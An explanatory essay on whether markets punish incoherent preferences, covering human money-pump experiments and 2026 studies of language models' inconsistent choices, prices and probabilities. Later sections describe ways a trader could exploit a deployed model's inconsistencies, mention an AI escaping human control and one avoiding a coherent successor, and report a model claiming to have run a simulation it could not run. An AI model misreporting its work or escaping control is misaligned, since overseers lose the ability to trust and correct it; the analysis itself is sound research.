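More competitors don't always lower prices much. Laibson considers customers who misjudge the value of each product by a random amount and buy the one that looks best. They tend to choose a product they have overestimated, which allows sellers to charge more than it costs to make. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an increase from 10 sellers to 100 reduces this markup by only 39%, and about a third of it would remain even with a million sellers. If the errors follow a uniform distribution, the same increase from 10 to 100 reduces the markup by 90%.

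### Which traders keep their wealth

Markets might also punish incoherence more slowly, by moving wealth from traders who make mistakes to those who don't. Economists call this the *market selection hypothesis*, though it concerns the accuracy of beliefs rather than their coherence.

Suppose Erin and Frank repeatedly bet on a fair coin. They start with equal wealth and bet all they have on every toss, dividing it between heads and tails in proportion to their degrees of belief. After each toss, they split the pot in proportion to what each bet on the side that came up. Erin has the correct degree of belief in heads, 0.5, while Frank has 0.6 in heads and 0.4 in tails.

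Each heads multiplies the ratio of Erin's wealth to Frank's by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. One of each multiplies the ratio by about 1.04. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Erin has nearly eight times as much as Frank, and after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, she has over 700 million times as much.

Frank's beliefs are perfectly coherent. Suppose Grace replaces Erin, and believes in heads to degree 0.5 and in tails to degree 0.6. A bookmaker could take 10 cents from her by selling her, at her own prices, one ticket that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails. But in this market she only divides her money between heads and tails, in the ratio of 5 to 6. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, she has about five times as much as Frank. She does better because she bets at nearly the right odds, and her incoherence costs her nothing unless a bookmaker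 sells her both tickets.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, show that selection of this kind in a full economic model requires that people can trade on every possible outcome, that they are equally patient, and that the economy's total wealth stays within fixed limits. Under these conditions, traders whose beliefs are further from the truth than others' eventually lose almost everything, whatever their attitude to risk. Equal patience matters because a trader who saves more can outlast one who forecasts better. If people can't trade on every outcome, a trader with correct beliefs may disappear while one with mistaken beliefs survives.

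Coherence matters indirectly in this model. Other things being equal, the market favors traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and start out giving some credence to the truth, because they learn the truth. A coherent trader who rules out the truth from the start gets no such benefit.

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer, Summers and colleagues, 1991) describes traders who underestimate risk and so buy more of a risky asset than equally cautious people with accurate beliefs would. Since risky assets tend to pay more on average, the mistaken traders may earn more as a result and come to own most of the wealth.

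For example, suppose a stock is equally likely to rise by 30% or fall by 20% each year. A cautious investor who understands the risk keeps a quarter of their wealth in the stock and the rest in cash. Another investor is equally cautious but underestimates the risk, and keeps half in the stock. After 50 good years and 50 bad ones, the first has about 2.9 times their original wealth and the second about 5.6 times. But an investor so overconfident that they borrowed enough to hold twice their wealth in the stock would lose 4% over each pair of one good and one bad year.

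The overconfident investor has more money, but the accurate one may be content to have chosen safety over growth. In De Long and colleagues' model, the traders' mistakes also don't affect prices, so they survive more easily than they would if they had to pay more for the stocks they overvalued. Survival in a market is weak evidence of accurate beliefs, and even weaker evidence of coherence. A firm whose directors vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A can stay in business if people like its products.

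### Money pumps in the laboratory

Experimenters have tried to pump people directly, using an inconsistency called a *preference reversal*. In a standard version, people choose between two bets:

- The safer bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people prefer to play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5. An experimenter can sell them the riskier bet for $5, let them swap it for the safer one, which they prefer, and buy that back for $3. The person now has no bet and $2 less.

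This works only if the person will buy at the price they named. If they named the lowest price at which they would sell, they may refuse to pay that much, and then the money pump fails.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies and found four studies that tested whether these inconsistencies cost people money. One of the four, Chu and Chu's *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), used trades to exploit participants' preference reversals. Reversals fell from 39 to 5 when each person faced at most two such trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit.

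The other three studies had broadly similar results. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after the ninth. In Cherry and Shogren (2007), only 2 of 54 participants still showed reversals after three rounds. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) is a partial exception, because exploitation didn't make reversals less frequent. But reversals were already rare, and their average cost fell by 39%.

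These experiments show that people can be vulnerable to a money pump, but only briefly. Conditions were unusually good for the exploiter, since participants stated their preferences and the experimenter could trade with them at no cost. If a pump stops working so quickly under these conditions, a trader probably couldn't make a living from one elsewhere.

It is less clear whether ordinary markets have the same effect. Arkes and colleagues also review studies in which people traded or made repeated choices but nobody exploited their reversals. In one by Cox and Grether (1996), participants bid for the bets in auctions where the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Reversals became much less common over five rounds. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience eliminated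 the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the riskier bet but put a higher price on the safer one. So experience doesn't reliably make people consistent unless their inconsistency visibly costs them money.

### The dispute over the cost of incoherence

Arkes and colleagues argue that this pattern is general, and that there is little evidence that incoherence costs people money or that costly incoherence lasts. They looked for evidence on several kinds of inconsistency:

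- In 107 articles on money pumps and cyclic preferences, they found no case of a person whom anyone had continually exploited.
- In hundreds of articles on *framing*, where people choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words, they found only some negotiation experiments in which results could affect students' grades.
- In 200 publications on people whose preference between two options changes when a third becomes available, they found no demonstrated costs.

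Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved further attention. Participants in that study placed hypothetical bets as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. An earlier experiment had found the same mistake with real payoffs, but neither study tested whether people would keep making the mistake once someone exploited them.

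Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence could be costly despite the lack of evidence. Researchers may have taken the costs for granted and never looked for them, or they may have looked, found none and not published the result. The first explanation seems likely, because only four of 1,036 articles tested for costs.

A reviewer of the paper by Arkes and colleagues raised financial markets as a counterexample, since many analysts spend their time looking for others' inconsistencies. Arkes and colleagues replied that irrational trading need not be incoherent. For example, stock returns vary with the weather, and someone who buys more on sunny days may be making a costly mistake without violating any rule of consistency.

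They also cite studies in which coherence didn't help. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, for probabilities about a prostate cancer screening test. They checked whether each person's answers fit together according to Bayes' rule and how closely they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. But the study is a weak test of whether incoherence is harmful, because the men's beliefs about the test's benefits and drawbacks didn't explain whether they took it, and inconsistent beliefs can't do much harm if people don't act on them.

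Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave over 800 people 72 decision problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after adjusting for income, success in school and attitudes to risk.

Arkes and colleagues describe a model of an animal looking for food in winter. The animal uses one unit of energy in each period and starves if it runs out. Patch A is completely safe but gives it two units only half the time. Patches B and C carry a tiny risk from predators and give it two units 55% and 75% of the time, respectively. Over a wide range of energy reserves, the animal is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

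The animal probably chooses this way because it will face the same pair of patches again. If C is available, the animal can stay safe in A for now and go to C when its reserves run low. B replenishes its reserves much more slowly, so if B is the only alternative, the animal has to go there earlier. Its apparent inconsistency is therefore evidence of good planning. A defender of transitivity could say that "A when C is available later" and "A when B is available later" are different options, which would leave no cycle. A trader couldn't exploit the animal either, since offering it a new patch would change what it could count on later.

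However, Laibson describes auction experiments in which sellers made money from buyers' inconsistency. Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions on eBay with different shipping charges. Auctions with free shipping brought in $7.54, and those with a $3.99 charge brought in $10.14, including the charge. A buyer who cared only about the total cost would have bid $3.99 less when there was a charge. In 76 later iPod auctions, a $1 increase in shipping raised the seller's revenue by $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout, and by 66 cents when it appeared at the top of the page.

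Some of those buyers may not have noticed the shipping charge, but that explanation is weaker when the charge was at the top of the page. Buyers who saw it and still treated a dollar of shipping as less than a dollar of price were valuing the same money in two ways. They lost money this way in a real market, without anyone leading them through a cycle of trades.

The strongest evidence that consistent people do better comes from Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?* They gave members of a large panel of Dutch households the investment task described earlier, and scored the consistency of their choices with the CCEI. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, after controlling for current income, education and family structure. The difference changed little after also controlling for past income, risk tolerance and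 personality.

If two households were otherwise alike and the less consistent one had €100,000, the other would have €115,000 to €119,000. The study doesn't show what caused this difference. People who choose carefully on a screen may also plan their savings carefully, and wealthier people may have had more practice at investing. Nobody in the study exploited anyone, so the result fits either a market where inconsistent people waste money or one where others take it from them.

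It is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that consistency in a similar experiment didn't predict consistency in a supermarket. The experimental score may measure some broader ability that helps people manage money, in which case making someone more consistent wouldn't by itself make them richer. Household wealth also reflects decades of decisions, so it may depend on a general ability that is hard to detect in a few months of food purchases.

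### Why money pumps are rare

The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* lists several possible reasons why cases of money-pumping are hard to find. The conditions may be too specific for an exploiter to find, the gains on each trade may be too small, or people may recognise that they are being exploited and refuse to keep trading.

Incoherent households escape exploitation partly because the gains from exploiting them are small. Echenique, Lee and Shum estimated that two years of inconsistent grocery shopping exposed the typical inconsistent household to a loss of about $50. A trader would have had to study all the household's receipts to find the inconsistencies, then persuade it to make trades it had never considered. But trading costs can't explain why money pumps stopped working in the laboratory, where trading had no costs.

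Learning explains the laboratory results better than refusing to continue does, and it protects people more. Someone who walks away from one trader but keeps the same preferences can be exploited by the next. In most of the experiments, people stopped showing the reversals, so a new trader using the same trick would have found little to exploit. Some people may not have needed to learn, since *On money pumps* (2001) proves that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to pumps, without passing up opportunities to gain.

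Not knowing other people's preferences was probably a large obstacle for traders in the past, but it is a smaller one for companies that keep detailed records of their customers. These companies seem to have found better uses for what they know. Laibson reports that Ru and Schoar (2018) found that credit card companies offer less educated customers low introductory interest rates combined with much higher fees for paying late or going over the limit. The companies can do this without knowing whether any of those customers has cyclic preferences.

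The best explanation for why firms that could run money pumps don't bother seems to be that they have easier ways to profit. Laibson gives the example of a printer that cost $29.99 and, at the recommended 500 pages a month, would use $2,400 worth of ink in four years. Only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the price of ink per page. The manufacturer can sell the same printer to everyone without finding out what each customer prefers. The cost is also harder to notice than a pump, because the printer's owner gets something for every payment. An owner with perfectly coherent preferences who hadn't looked up the price would pay just as much for ink.

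## How coherent current language models are

People in laboratory experiments stopped showing preference reversals once a trader had exploited them a few times. A language model can't learn this way if each question comes in a new chat, where it has no record of its earlier answers. An experimenter can therefore ask it thousands of related questions and check whether the answers are consistent.

### Choosing between investments

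*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of option A and option B, and the model had to reply with one letter, without reasoning first. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, to GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

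A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Buchanan and Foster count a model as preferring the option it is more likely to name. By this standard, all 12 models always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Cycles were also rare. Four models satisfied transitivity in every case tested, and seven did so in 96% to 99% of cases. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%, a result that Buchanan and Foster include in their table but overlook in their text. Some of those failures may be due to chance, because they had to estimate the proprietary models' probabilities from repeated answers.

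They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. It values an investment with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. This is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the return, so a model that fits it well is acting much like an expected utility maximiser, at least with these investments. For the seven open models, the function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly they preferred one option to another.

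The models did much worse when only the presentation changed. A model choosing between two identical investments should be equally likely to answer A or B, but GPT-4o named the same letter more than 99% of the time. Most of the open models tended to pick the first option.

Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two also changed the models' odds of choosing one of those two over the other. The score for this test is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, whose odds changed by a factor of about 15. Despite these changes, the models usually remained more likely to choose the same one of the original two.

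Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite the name, it is different from the vNM independence axiom, which Buchanan and Foster didn't test directly. Their test of "completeness" measures how often a model answers with one of the letters on offer, which has little to do with the vNM completeness axiom. A model that has to pick a letter can't reveal a preferential gap.

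The high scores for transitivity also depend on a correction. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and combined the answers to cancel any bias towards one position. This makes sense for finding an underlying preference, but a trader could choose the order. Suppose a model holds one of two nearly equal investments and tends to pick whichever comes first. The trader could list the other one first and charge a fee to swap, then reverse the order and charge again to swap back. The fee would have to be small, since Buchanan and Foster found that position affected choices only when the options were identical or nearly so.

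### Prices that don't fit together

A model can rank options consistently and still put inconsistent prices on them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a customer to six models and asked how much the customer would pay for an item, such as a flight. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the customer to find it exactly as attractive as another.

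Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay $400 for a direct flight and $340 for one with a stop, a difference of $60. But when it compares the two flights at the same price, it estimates that the direct one could cost $100 more before the traveller stopped preferring it. No pair of values fits all three answers. The closest pair is about $413 and $327, which misses each answer by about $13.

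Ford and colleagues measured this distance for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They wrote three customer descriptions for each and asked every question 15 times, each time in a separate chat. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) that remained after finding the best-fitting values, as a percentage of the average listed price:

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
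| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger errors there don't show that models are worse at judging hotels. For five models, the errors were too large to be due to chance for every one of the nine customers. For Qwen, this was true for only four customers, although its hotel error was the highest. Its answers probably varied more from one chat to the next, which makes a consistent error harder to detect. The number of failed tests is therefore a poor measure of how incoherent a model is.

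Most of the inconsistency came from the difference between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds differed significantly in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons and clearly favored opposite offers in one to six of them.

A trader could profit even if the model always preferred the same flight, as long as the amount by which it preferred that flight changed. Suppose a booking system relies on the model in the flight example and already holds the ticket with a stop. If it compares the flights directly, it will pay $90 for an upgrade it values at $100. If the trader can then get it to price the flights separately, it will value the difference at $60 and accept $70 to swap back. It ends up with its original ticket and $20 less than it started with.

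Ford and colleagues also compared each model's direct answer about a change, such as moving from one offer to another, with the sum of its answers for two smaller steps through an intermediate point. The two results differed significantly in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model, but rarely favored opposite offers. In a small additional test, every model's error was larger with eight or 16 steps than with two.

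Like the total money pump for shoppers, these errors are measured against a quasilinear utility function, so they would include any effect of a customer's wealth on what they are willing to pay. The models were also judging someone else's preferences, and a poor guess about a stranger's taste in hotels is different from an inconsistent preference. But if a company lets a model buy things for its customers, those judgments determine what the model buys. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people might do no better.

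### Dutch books against stated probabilities

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that three models gave for future events. They tested three rules, with ten sets of questions for each:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1.
- An event can't be less likely than a narrower event that implies it.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

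Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three rules when it answered in separate chats. It gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. A bookmaker could sell it a ticket paying $1 on each outcome, charge $1.23 for the pair, and pay back exactly $1. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

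In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, where a model could see its earlier answers, violations fell to three of the 30 sets for Gemini and one for Gemma 4 31B. The third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, also improved markedly.

Some of the violations in separate chats may be random variation. The models' replies were partly random, so the same question could get different answers, and any difference counted as a violation. At least one pair of descriptions also wasn't equivalent. One was about whether courts would "block" certain voting restrictions and the other about whether courts would "strike them down", but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

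Filbry and colleagues recorded only whether each set of answers allowed a Dutch book. They argue that the size of the loss is uninformative because a bookmaker can make it as large as it likes by raising the stakes. That is true of a loss in dollars, but Schervish and colleagues solved this problem by dividing the loss by the stakes. Gemini also gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. With $1 tickets, it would lose 5 cents on the election and 23 cents on Taiwan. The loss on Taiwan is more than four times as large whenever the stakes are the same for both, but a yes-or-no test treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

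An earlier paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024), measured the size of such mistakes. It scored forecasts by the profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits inconsistent prices, could guarantee. Models with better consistency scores also tended to make more accurate forecasts. This is useful because an evaluator can check consistency before the outcomes are known. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model could get a perfect consistency score by giving every question and its negation a probability of 50%.

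Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their beliefs correctly. They invented classes of protein, told the models how likely each class was to produce various measurements, and asked for new probabilities after each result. In one example, Gemma 4 gave the most likely class a probability of 64% when it had to answer immediately. The correct figure was 97%, which the model gave when it could reason first.

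On a harder problem that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no way to run one but described doing so, and it gave 85% to a class with a true probability of 26%. When it could run code, it gave 27%. A model's coherence can therefore depend on its memory, time to reason and tools, all of which its deployers control.

### Whether coherence rises with scale

The best-known claim about trends in coherence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the team asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, with outcomes as different as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

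Researchers usually fit a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and some random noise. They treat a language model's preferences as coherent to the extent that these utilities predict its choices.

At least two later papers have fitted such utilities again to answer different questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeated the experiment with 50 of the original 510 outcomes to test whether a model's utilities stay the same across deployment contexts. It argues that context changes a model's preferences. If so, a model could have a coherent ranking in each context without having one overall, and a trader who could move it between contexts could exploit the difference.

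*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to about 9,100 choices for a typical combination of model and topic, and reported a gap between these utilities and how models behave. *AI Revealed Preferences* mentions a 2026 study of models' actual choices that found only moderate coherence. A utility function that predicts what a model says it prefers may therefore not predict well what it will trade.

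Buchanan and Foster's results allow a rough check of the trend, because they tested smaller and larger models from the same developers. In each cell, the smaller model's score comes first:

| Models | Transitivity | Treats identical options alike | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957, 0.983 | 0.014, 0.001 | 0.644, 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994, 1.000 | 0.836, 0.269 | 0.920, 0.763 |
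| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.008, 0.009 | 0.586, 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857, 1.000 | 0.072, 0.000 | 0.498, 0.503 |

In every pair, the larger model was at least as transitive as the smaller one, which fits the claim. But it was usually no better, and sometimes much worse, at ignoring irrelevant features of the question.

But the last two scores partly measure indecision. A model that chooses almost at random will treat identical options alike and barely react to a third option. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score in both columns, and its choices also responded least to the investments' returns and risks. In the Qwen and Llama pairs, the larger model was more decisive, which may explain some of its lower scores. That doesn't explain the GPT-4o pair, in which the larger model was less decisive. Four pairs can't settle the question, but they suggest that the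 answer depends on which kind of coherence one measures.

Another line of research uses the word "incoherence" differently, which may be why it seems to contradict the claim about scale. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. It divides a model's error into bias, which stays the same over repeated attempts, and variance, which changes between them, and defines incoherence as the share of error due to variance.

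Hägele and colleagues measure a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 14, and another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0, while the second's is all variance, so its incoherence is 1. This measure doesn't test whether a model satisfies the vNM axioms. A model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A on every attempt would have no variance, but a money pump could exploit it. So Hägele and colleagues' finding that models' errors become more incoherent the longer they reason doesn't conflict with Filbry and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves credal coherence.

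### The argument that next-word predictors must be incoherent

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that training can't remove these inconsistencies, because choosing the likeliest next words is a different task from choosing the best action. Suppose a model spreads its probability over four ways of ranking A, B and C:

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
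|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6, because A is above B in the first and third rankings. Similarly, it gives "B" 0.6 against C, and "C" 0.6 against A. If it always gives the most likely answer, its choices form a cycle, even though each ranking is transitive. Majority votes by a firm's directors can form a cycle for the same reason.

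Goldstein makes a similar argument about beliefs. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model considers three hypotheses about their chances:

| Probability of the hypothesis | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answers are 30% for A and 40% for B. Two of the hypotheses give 30% for "A or B", so 30% is the most likely answer there, with a total probability of 0.6. With tickets that pay $100, the model would buy A for $30 and B for $40, sell "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happened. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

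The argument requires that the model's probabilities for different questions reflect a single set of hypotheses, and that the model is uncertain enough between them. Goldstein defends both assumptions by saying that models are trained on varied human text, and that this training rewards them for spreading their probability over many answers. He accepts that a model could avoid the problem by giving one answer with near certainty, but thinks its training discourages this.

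The evidence suggests that models can do this more often than he expects. Four of Buchanan and Foster's models had no cycles among the investments tested. A model that reasons before it answers can also write out the average of the hypotheses, which makes 21% the most likely thing to write next. Gemma 4 did this in its exact calculation for the invented proteins, so next-word prediction doesn't rule out coherent answers.

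Goldstein's argument is strongest against a model that answers each question in a new chat. He accepts that it may not apply within a single chat, where the model can use its earlier answers to make the next one consistent. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be coherent across all its chats, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one. Filbry and colleagues found a large difference in coherence between answers given in separate chats and answers given in the same chat.

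It is hard to infer an agent's preferences from a language model's output probabilities. A 0.6 probability of writing "A" could reflect a weak preference for A, uncertainty about which of several characters the model is playing, or a habit of naming the first option. To a trader, the difference matters less than whether chats share a budget. If every chat draws on the same company account, the company can lose money even if each chat is coherent. If each chat has its own budget and a record of its trades, the trader has to find a cycle within one conversation.

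Even a model with a sensible ranking may be exploitable if its separate chats share an account. Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, in proportion to each word's probability. Suppose a model would pay a penny to swap B for A in 90% of chats, and to swap A for B in 10%. A trader could keep offering to swap A for B in new chats until the model accepted, then charge it again to swap back. The model would accept the bad swap after ten attempts on average. A limit on repeated offers or a record of past trades would stop this.

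### Inconsistent answers and actual losses

None of these studies used a money pump to take money or any other resource from a deployed model. Buchanan and Foster's investments were hypothetical, Ford and colleagues asked for prices at which nobody traded, and Filbry and colleagues worked out bets that nobody placed. Goldstein's money pumps are thought experiments. These studies show that models give inconsistent answers, sometimes by large margins, but anyone running an actual pump would also have to get past spending limits, transaction records and human supervision.

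Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that had turned against them. He notes that such a system could protect itself by keeping its earlier choices in view, so he recommends short conversations. That might work for a chatbot whose operator controls its memory, but an AI system that had escaped human control could keep a list of its trades.

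## Whether competition between AI systems would make incoherence costly

The inconsistencies in language models' answers could be worth money to a trader who got past spending limits and human supervisors. That may become easier if AI systems do most of their buying and selling with one another. Some writers expect incoherent systems to lose so much in such a market that mainly coherent ones would be left. Their argument has four steps:

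1. Competing systems will meet exploiters that can find their inconsistencies.
2. The exploiters will take resources from them.
3. Developers will correct or replace systems that lose resources, or richer rivals will crowd them out.
4. The systems that remain will be more coherent.

### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems will converge on the kind of agent von Neumann described in his work on economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he added that advanced AI systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency.

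In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that adversaries have an incentive to look for irrationalities such as cyclic preferences and make money from them, so other agents push everyone towards rationality. He thinks evolution works similarly, because competing species benefit from finding each other's irrational behaviour.

But Omohundro also points out that economics and evolution put pressure only on flaws that a competitor is currently exploiting. He expects an AI that can rewrite itself to go further, by considering every vulnerability it might have and removing those that don't take too many resources to fix. So by his account, competition puts less pressure on flaws than self-modification does, and the argument about competing systems relies on competition.

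In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that incoherence can be wasteful even without an adversary. His example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 for a taxi on each leg and spends $150 to end up where it started. The agent may notice the waste, or its programmers may decide they don't want to pay for the rides, and neither needs to know any theorems about coherence. Yudkowsky therefore expects strong, general optimisation to remove any behaviour that is clearly worse than some easy alternative.

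*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives another case of loss without an exploiter. A hospital administrator can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. An administrator who only wants to save lives but chooses the transplant over the machine could have saved two more people and spent $900,000 less.

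Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* counts an agent as exploited only if its loss is someone else's gain. The taxi rides and the hospital budget are therefore examples of waste, and even an AI with no rivals would have a reason to avoid it. Competition adds the possibility that someone will deliberately look for the agent's mistakes.

### Whether anyone will exploit the flaws

In his paper on whether AI will avoid exploitation, Bales accepts part of the argument. He agrees that developers will work hard to make advanced AI capable, keep the best systems and drop the others, and use AI to improve AI. He thinks this will probably make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise have been. But he doubts that it will make them immune, because immunity has smaller benefits and greater downsides than it seems to.

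An agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that nobody attempts. An attempt is likely only if others know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and can. For example, if an AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

Bales uses company boards as evidence that agents with exploitable preferences can survive competition. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority votes will then form a cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Democracies also compete for money and power, and one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the next Z to X. Either these cycles do little harm in practice, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

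The examples are suggestive, and Bales doesn't claim more than that. But boards and governments act slowly, which gives them a protection that an AI might lack. A board meets a few times a year and outsiders usually can't put motions to it, so a trader might need years to lead it through a cycle of factory sales. A purchasing agent that answers every offer within a second could complete the same cycle before anyone checked its account.

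Bales points out that an exploiter that couldn't money-pump a perfectly coherent AI could still use fraud, economic power, military threats or better knowledge of the stock market. This weakens the claim that coherent systems will keep their resources, though an AI that blocks one method of attack is still safer than one that blocks none.

### What coherence costs

Making an AI coherent takes work that its developers could put into something else. If investors are profiting at a trading system's expense because they understand the market better than it does, its developers may gain more by improving its forecasts than by checking whether its preferences are cyclic.

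Coherence also takes computation. An agent that keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible combinations to consider. It can group them into a few broad categories, which makes maximising expected utility practical but loses detail that might matter. Bales therefore thinks an AI could approximate an expected utility maximiser, but that a closer approximation would take more computation.

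He describes a less obvious drawback for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to remove or reverse one of these, and it might make the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the first AI considers a worse outcome. An incoherent AI may therefore have a reason not to build a coherent successor, provided it cares about the outcome itself and not just about who gets it.

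Arbital also accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation. In its example, an agent judges a theorem it hasn't proved. The agent might give the theorem alone a probability of 40%. But when asked how likely it is that the theorem and a helpful intermediate result are both true, it might see how a proof could go and answer 60%, even though the pair can't be more likely than the theorem alone.

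The article therefore predicts that people won't be able to foresee any large violation of coherence in an advanced agent. The agent should be able to remove any violation simple enough for a person to predict, and should have reason to remove any that matters. The article makes an exception for harmless inconsistencies, since removing them isn't worth even a little computing power.

This is fairly close to Bales's position, but it offers little protection in a market of AI systems. An agent could look coherent to every human observer and still have flaws that a rival with more computing power could find.

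Bales ends with a weaker claim that he finds more plausible. On this view, development will push AI systems towards resembling agents that can't be exploited, especially in situations they are likely to encounter, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI that buys computing time all day would probably come to price it consistently, but it might still have cyclic preferences about paintings, which it never buys.

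### Who would correct an incoherent system

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, lists three main ways an argument about coherence could change an actual machine in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). The agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may have an advantage in competition.

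She gives the example of an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for something no better than the original membership. The assistant aimed to get its owner a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but it weighted these aims differently in different comparisons.

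AI Impacts sets out roughly what has to be true for an agent like this to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences aren't written down anywhere.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent. It could conclude instead that losing the money was good, because each exchange along the way was good.
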